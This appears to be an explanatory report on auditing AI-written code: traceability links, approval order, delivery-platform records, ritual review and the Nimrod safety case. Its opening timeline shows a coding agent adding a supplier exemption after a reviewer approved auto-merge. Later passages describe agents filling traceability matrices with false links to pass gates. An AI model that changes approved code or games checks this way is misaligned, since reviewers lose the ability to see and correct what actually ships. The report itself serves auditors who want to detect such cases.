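| 10:45 | A reviewer approves the change and turns on automatic merging | Commit A |
| 11:05 | The agent adds the exemption for suppliers | Commit B |
| 11:15 | The tests pass again and the platform merges the change | Commit B |

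The link from the requirement to the function is correct throughout. The pull request has an approval and passing tests, but the reviewer never saw the exemption.

This sequence is possible on GitHub. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports that GitHub cancels automatic merging when someone without write access pushes new changes, but not when an agent with write access does. Two optional settings would prevent this sequence. One discards approvals when new commits arrive, and the other requires approval from someone other than the last person to push. Farrag and Saber list both as off by default, though they inferred this from instructions for turning the settings on.

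*From Traceability to Justifiability*, by Rashid Azarang, offers a way to test such a sequence. It sets four conditions for moving a system from one environment to the next, such as from testing to release:

- **Artifact.** The build that people evaluated is the build that they released.
- **Behavior.** Everything else that affects behavior is also the same, including any AI model, its instructions and its tools. Settings that are meant to differ between environments don't count.
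- **Evidence.** The test results come from this version and not from an earlier one.
- **Authority.** Someone entitled to approve the change approved what was actually released, in the right order relative to the evidence.

Commit B can meet the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because the approval came before the final code and the final test results. Azarang found no existing framework that checks the order of approval and evidence, although a script could do it wherever both records have timestamps.

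The same check applies to the requirement. If the product owner approved it on March 10, after the merge, the requirement may just describe what the agent had already built.

Even a correct sequence doesn't show that the reviewer read anything. Farrag and Saber examined 121 documents, including the manuals for four coding tools and the terms of seven providers. The terms generally make the user responsible for checking the output, but they found no record in any of the tools that anyone did. In GitHub's audit log, an approval has the same fields as a review that only comments. One tool, Cursor, can approve pull requests that it rates below a risk level set by the team, so the auditor also needs to check whether the approver was a person.

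These findings are about documentation and may be incomplete. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was absent and refuted five. The pull request usually shows more than the audit log does, including whether a review was an approval. GitHub keeps audit log entries for only 180 days, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, so a team that wants to rely on the log has to export it.

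### What delivery platforms record by default

Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms to find out what each one records by default. These platforms build, test and release software or serve AI models. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the digest.

| Recorded by default | 20 platforms for ordinary software | 27 platforms for AI models and agents |
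| --- | --- | --- |
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the release came from | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the full AI configuration | 0 | 0 |

Records of approval are fairly common, but records that identify exactly what somebody approved are less common. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms give the configuration a version number. This is weaker than a digest, because a configuration labeled version 7 may only point to files or models that someone can change without changing the number. That weakness matters for a product that contains an AI system. If a product's behavior depends only on its source code, a digest of the source is enough, even if AI wrote the code.

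An otherwise orderly process can fail if its records don't identify what was tested. In the case that prompted the study, a release had passed its required checks, but the field for the tested version was empty in all 14 evidence records.

Azarang then compared the stated functions of 30 public GitHub repositories with what outsiders could confirm, using a scale from 0 to 4. The last column applies the scale to the login example.

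| Level | Requirement for release | Login example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | The change goes live when the agent finishes |
| 1 | An approval | A reviewer approves, with or without tests |
| 2 | A passing check | Tests pass, but the result doesn't identify the build |
| 3 | A passing check tied to a digest | The test result identifies the exact build |
| 4 | Level 3, plus an approval tied to the same digest | The reviewer's approval names that build too |

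Level 2 isn't necessarily safer than level 1, since an approval and a test cover different risks.

Fifteen of the repositories were popular projects. The other 15 had adopted tools for attestation, meaning signed statements that tie a released file to the process that built it, and all 15 projects claimed level 3. Outsiders could confirm the claim for five, two fell short, and eight were undetermined. Seven of those eight published only source code on their release pages, so there was no built file there to check. Their built files may be on package registries with valid attestations, but the study didn't look there.

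Five of the seven repositories that could be measured met their claim. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. Azarang also first graded the source-only repositories as if they could be measured, then changed the rule after an outside check.

Claude graded both parts of the study. It made a second pass without access to the first, but the same model can repeat its mistakes. The two passes gave the same confirmed level for only 19 of the 30 repositories, though both identified the same five successes. The platform survey relies on vendors' documents, which may not match what their products do. Platforms also change, and Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

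The same problem can affect requirements and trace links, although the study didn't examine them. A report that lists requirement identifiers and passing tests is hard to verify if the auditor can't get the version of the code it describes.

### The case that links give false assurance

If a team can't release until every row of its traceability matrix has a link, the easiest way to release is to put any link in each row. An agent can do this in minutes. A team that copied DEBATER's proposals for iTrust into its matrix without checking them would have 1,513 links, about 12 per requirement, and 1,286 of them would be false. Adding links never lowers coverage, the share of requirements with at least one link, even if the links are false.

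Detailed records can mislead people in the same way. AuditCoder, the system that divides a task into subproblems, saves check results for each one. In the runs that Huang and colleagues reported, a language model judged the individual subproblems, and only the checks on the whole program ran code. A reader who saw a check result for every subproblem could easily assume that each had passed a test.

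The more serious objection is that complete records stop people from examining the code. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes "ritual review", in which a reviewer still approves or rejects changes but no longer understands them. Suppose a reviewer can properly check eight changes in an eight-hour day, but agents submit 40. To keep up, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each change instead of an hour, and will probably rely on whatever is quickest to read, such as a row of passed checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automatic checks makes this worse, because reviewers get more reassuring signals but no more time. A complete set of trace links could become another such signal.

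The paper is a conceptual argument with no data. It also claims that review stops working past a certain volume, but it doesn't measure that threshold.

### Whether people read what they approve

The available studies support part of this argument. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers projects that merge some changes without review. In those projects, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactoring and 25% of their bug fixes were merged unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human changes, depending on the type.

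The paper suggests that projects skip review where they think the risk is low, which is a sensible use of limited time. But this complicates an audit, because tests that nobody reviewed may be the evidence that linked code meets its requirement.

Other evidence conflicts with this. The share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell steadily over the period of that study. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Many of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they would be more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, though they may act differently when 40 changes are waiting.

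Bodkin and colleagues come closest to measuring reviewers' attention. In the open-source AI projects they studied, people continued to review about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But by the second quarter of 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 46% of the early 2024 rate for these pull requests, and to 36% for those with signs of AI use. Ritual review would produce this pattern, but the drop could also have a more innocent explanation. Regular contributors were submitting far more code, and the comment rate halves when a reviewer makes the same number of comments on a change twice as long, even if they read it just as carefully.

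Interviews show more directly why someone might approve code they don't understand. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, so they accepted the code and ran the tests.

The studies make it likely that many approvals involve little reading, but they don't show that extra checks or trace links are the cause. An auditor can't settle the question from the records, because careful and careless approvals look the same there.

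Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which test people instead of links. The people responsible for a piece of work must explain it at short notice without AI help, and a failure stops the release. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for links. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The paper reports no trial. People also forget work they once understood, so a poor explanation months later is weak evidence that they approved the work without understanding it.

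### What a failed safety case shows

A safety case is a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished not long before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified".

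Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the unresolved hazards included the fatal one and that officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed. Audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance.

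This is strong evidence that a safety record can reassure people while the danger remains. It also complicates the argument about false assurance, because the record showed that most hazards were unresolved and the project accepted it anyway. A traceability matrix with 40% of its rows empty would be just as useless if nobody had to act on it.

Haddon-Cave also warns against "archaeological" safety cases, assembled from old design documents decades later. Trace links recovered just before a certification carry a similar risk, since the tool and the reviewers search for reasons to justify the existing code. But the Nimrod is a single case, famous because it failed, so it can't show how often such records mislead people. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

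### What imperfect links are still good for

The main reply to the case against links is that they narrow a large search. On iTrust, DEBATER proposed 5% of the possible pairs, and those pairs contained 79% of the true links. A proposed pair was about 70 times as likely to be a true link as one that DEBATER left out. Records made during generation can also narrow a search. AuditCoder chose areas to repair in 44 of its failing programs, and the areas covered 22% of the subproblems on average. Of the 44 repairs, 30 passed tests that the system hadn't seen.

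Searching only the linked files doesn't help if the fault is elsewhere. An engineer who does this will never open the files behind iTrust's 59 missing links, and is more likely to make this mistake if the list of links looks reliable. Linked code is therefore a good place to start looking for a fault, but finding none there doesn't show that the project has none.

Links also make omissions easier to challenge. If a company links its pump safeguard to a function that only displays the pressure, an auditor can disprove the claim in minutes. Without the link, the auditor would have to search the whole program. Similarly, the Nimrod inquiry could point to hazards that the safety case itself listed as open, but it did so three years after the accident. Someone has to challenge the record earlier for this to help prevent an accident.

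An hour or two of checking random links would expose most matrices that an agent filled just to pass a gate. If 30% of the links in a matrix are false, the chance that ten random links are all correct is only 3%. But the check would miss an isolated false link on a critical requirement, an exemption inside correctly linked code, or an approval that someone gave without thinking.

Both sides are therefore right about different uses. Links are better than nothing if someone checks a sample of them and can stop a release over what they find. If a project only requires that links exist, they can be worse than none, because everyone can at least see from an empty matrix that nobody has checked.

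### Questions for an auditor

| Question | Failure it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Who chose the links in the sample, and from what list? | The team shows only its best links |
| Did a named person approve each requirement before the agent wrote the code? | A model wrote the requirement to fit the code |
| Did a tool infer the link, did software record it during the session, or did the author declare it? | An agent cited any valid identifier to make the build pass |
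| Which lines implement the requirement, and does its test fail when someone changes them? | The linked function displays the pressure but never stops the pump |
| Which version of the requirement did the reviewer compare with the code? | The sensor code checks the range but not the unit added later |
| Which lines in a linked function does no requirement explain? | Suppliers' accounts never lock |
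| For a few random requirements, who searched the whole codebase for missing links? | The tool left out files that share no words with the requirement |
| Does the approval refer to the commit that the team released? | The agent changed the code after the reviewer approved it |
| Did the test results come from that same build? | The field for the tested version is empty |
| Was the approver a person, and can they explain the change without AI help? | A tool approved the change, or a reviewer clicked without reading |
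| How many links did each reviewer confirm per hour? | Reviewers cleared flags without opening the code |
| Can someone outside the team get the files needed to check the claim? | The release page has no built file to compare with the attestation |
| How long will the approvals and session logs last? | The audit log expires after 180 days, or the vendor deletes the conversation |
| Who can stop a release because of a bad link or an empty row, and when did they last do it? | The project signs off with 40% of its hazards open |
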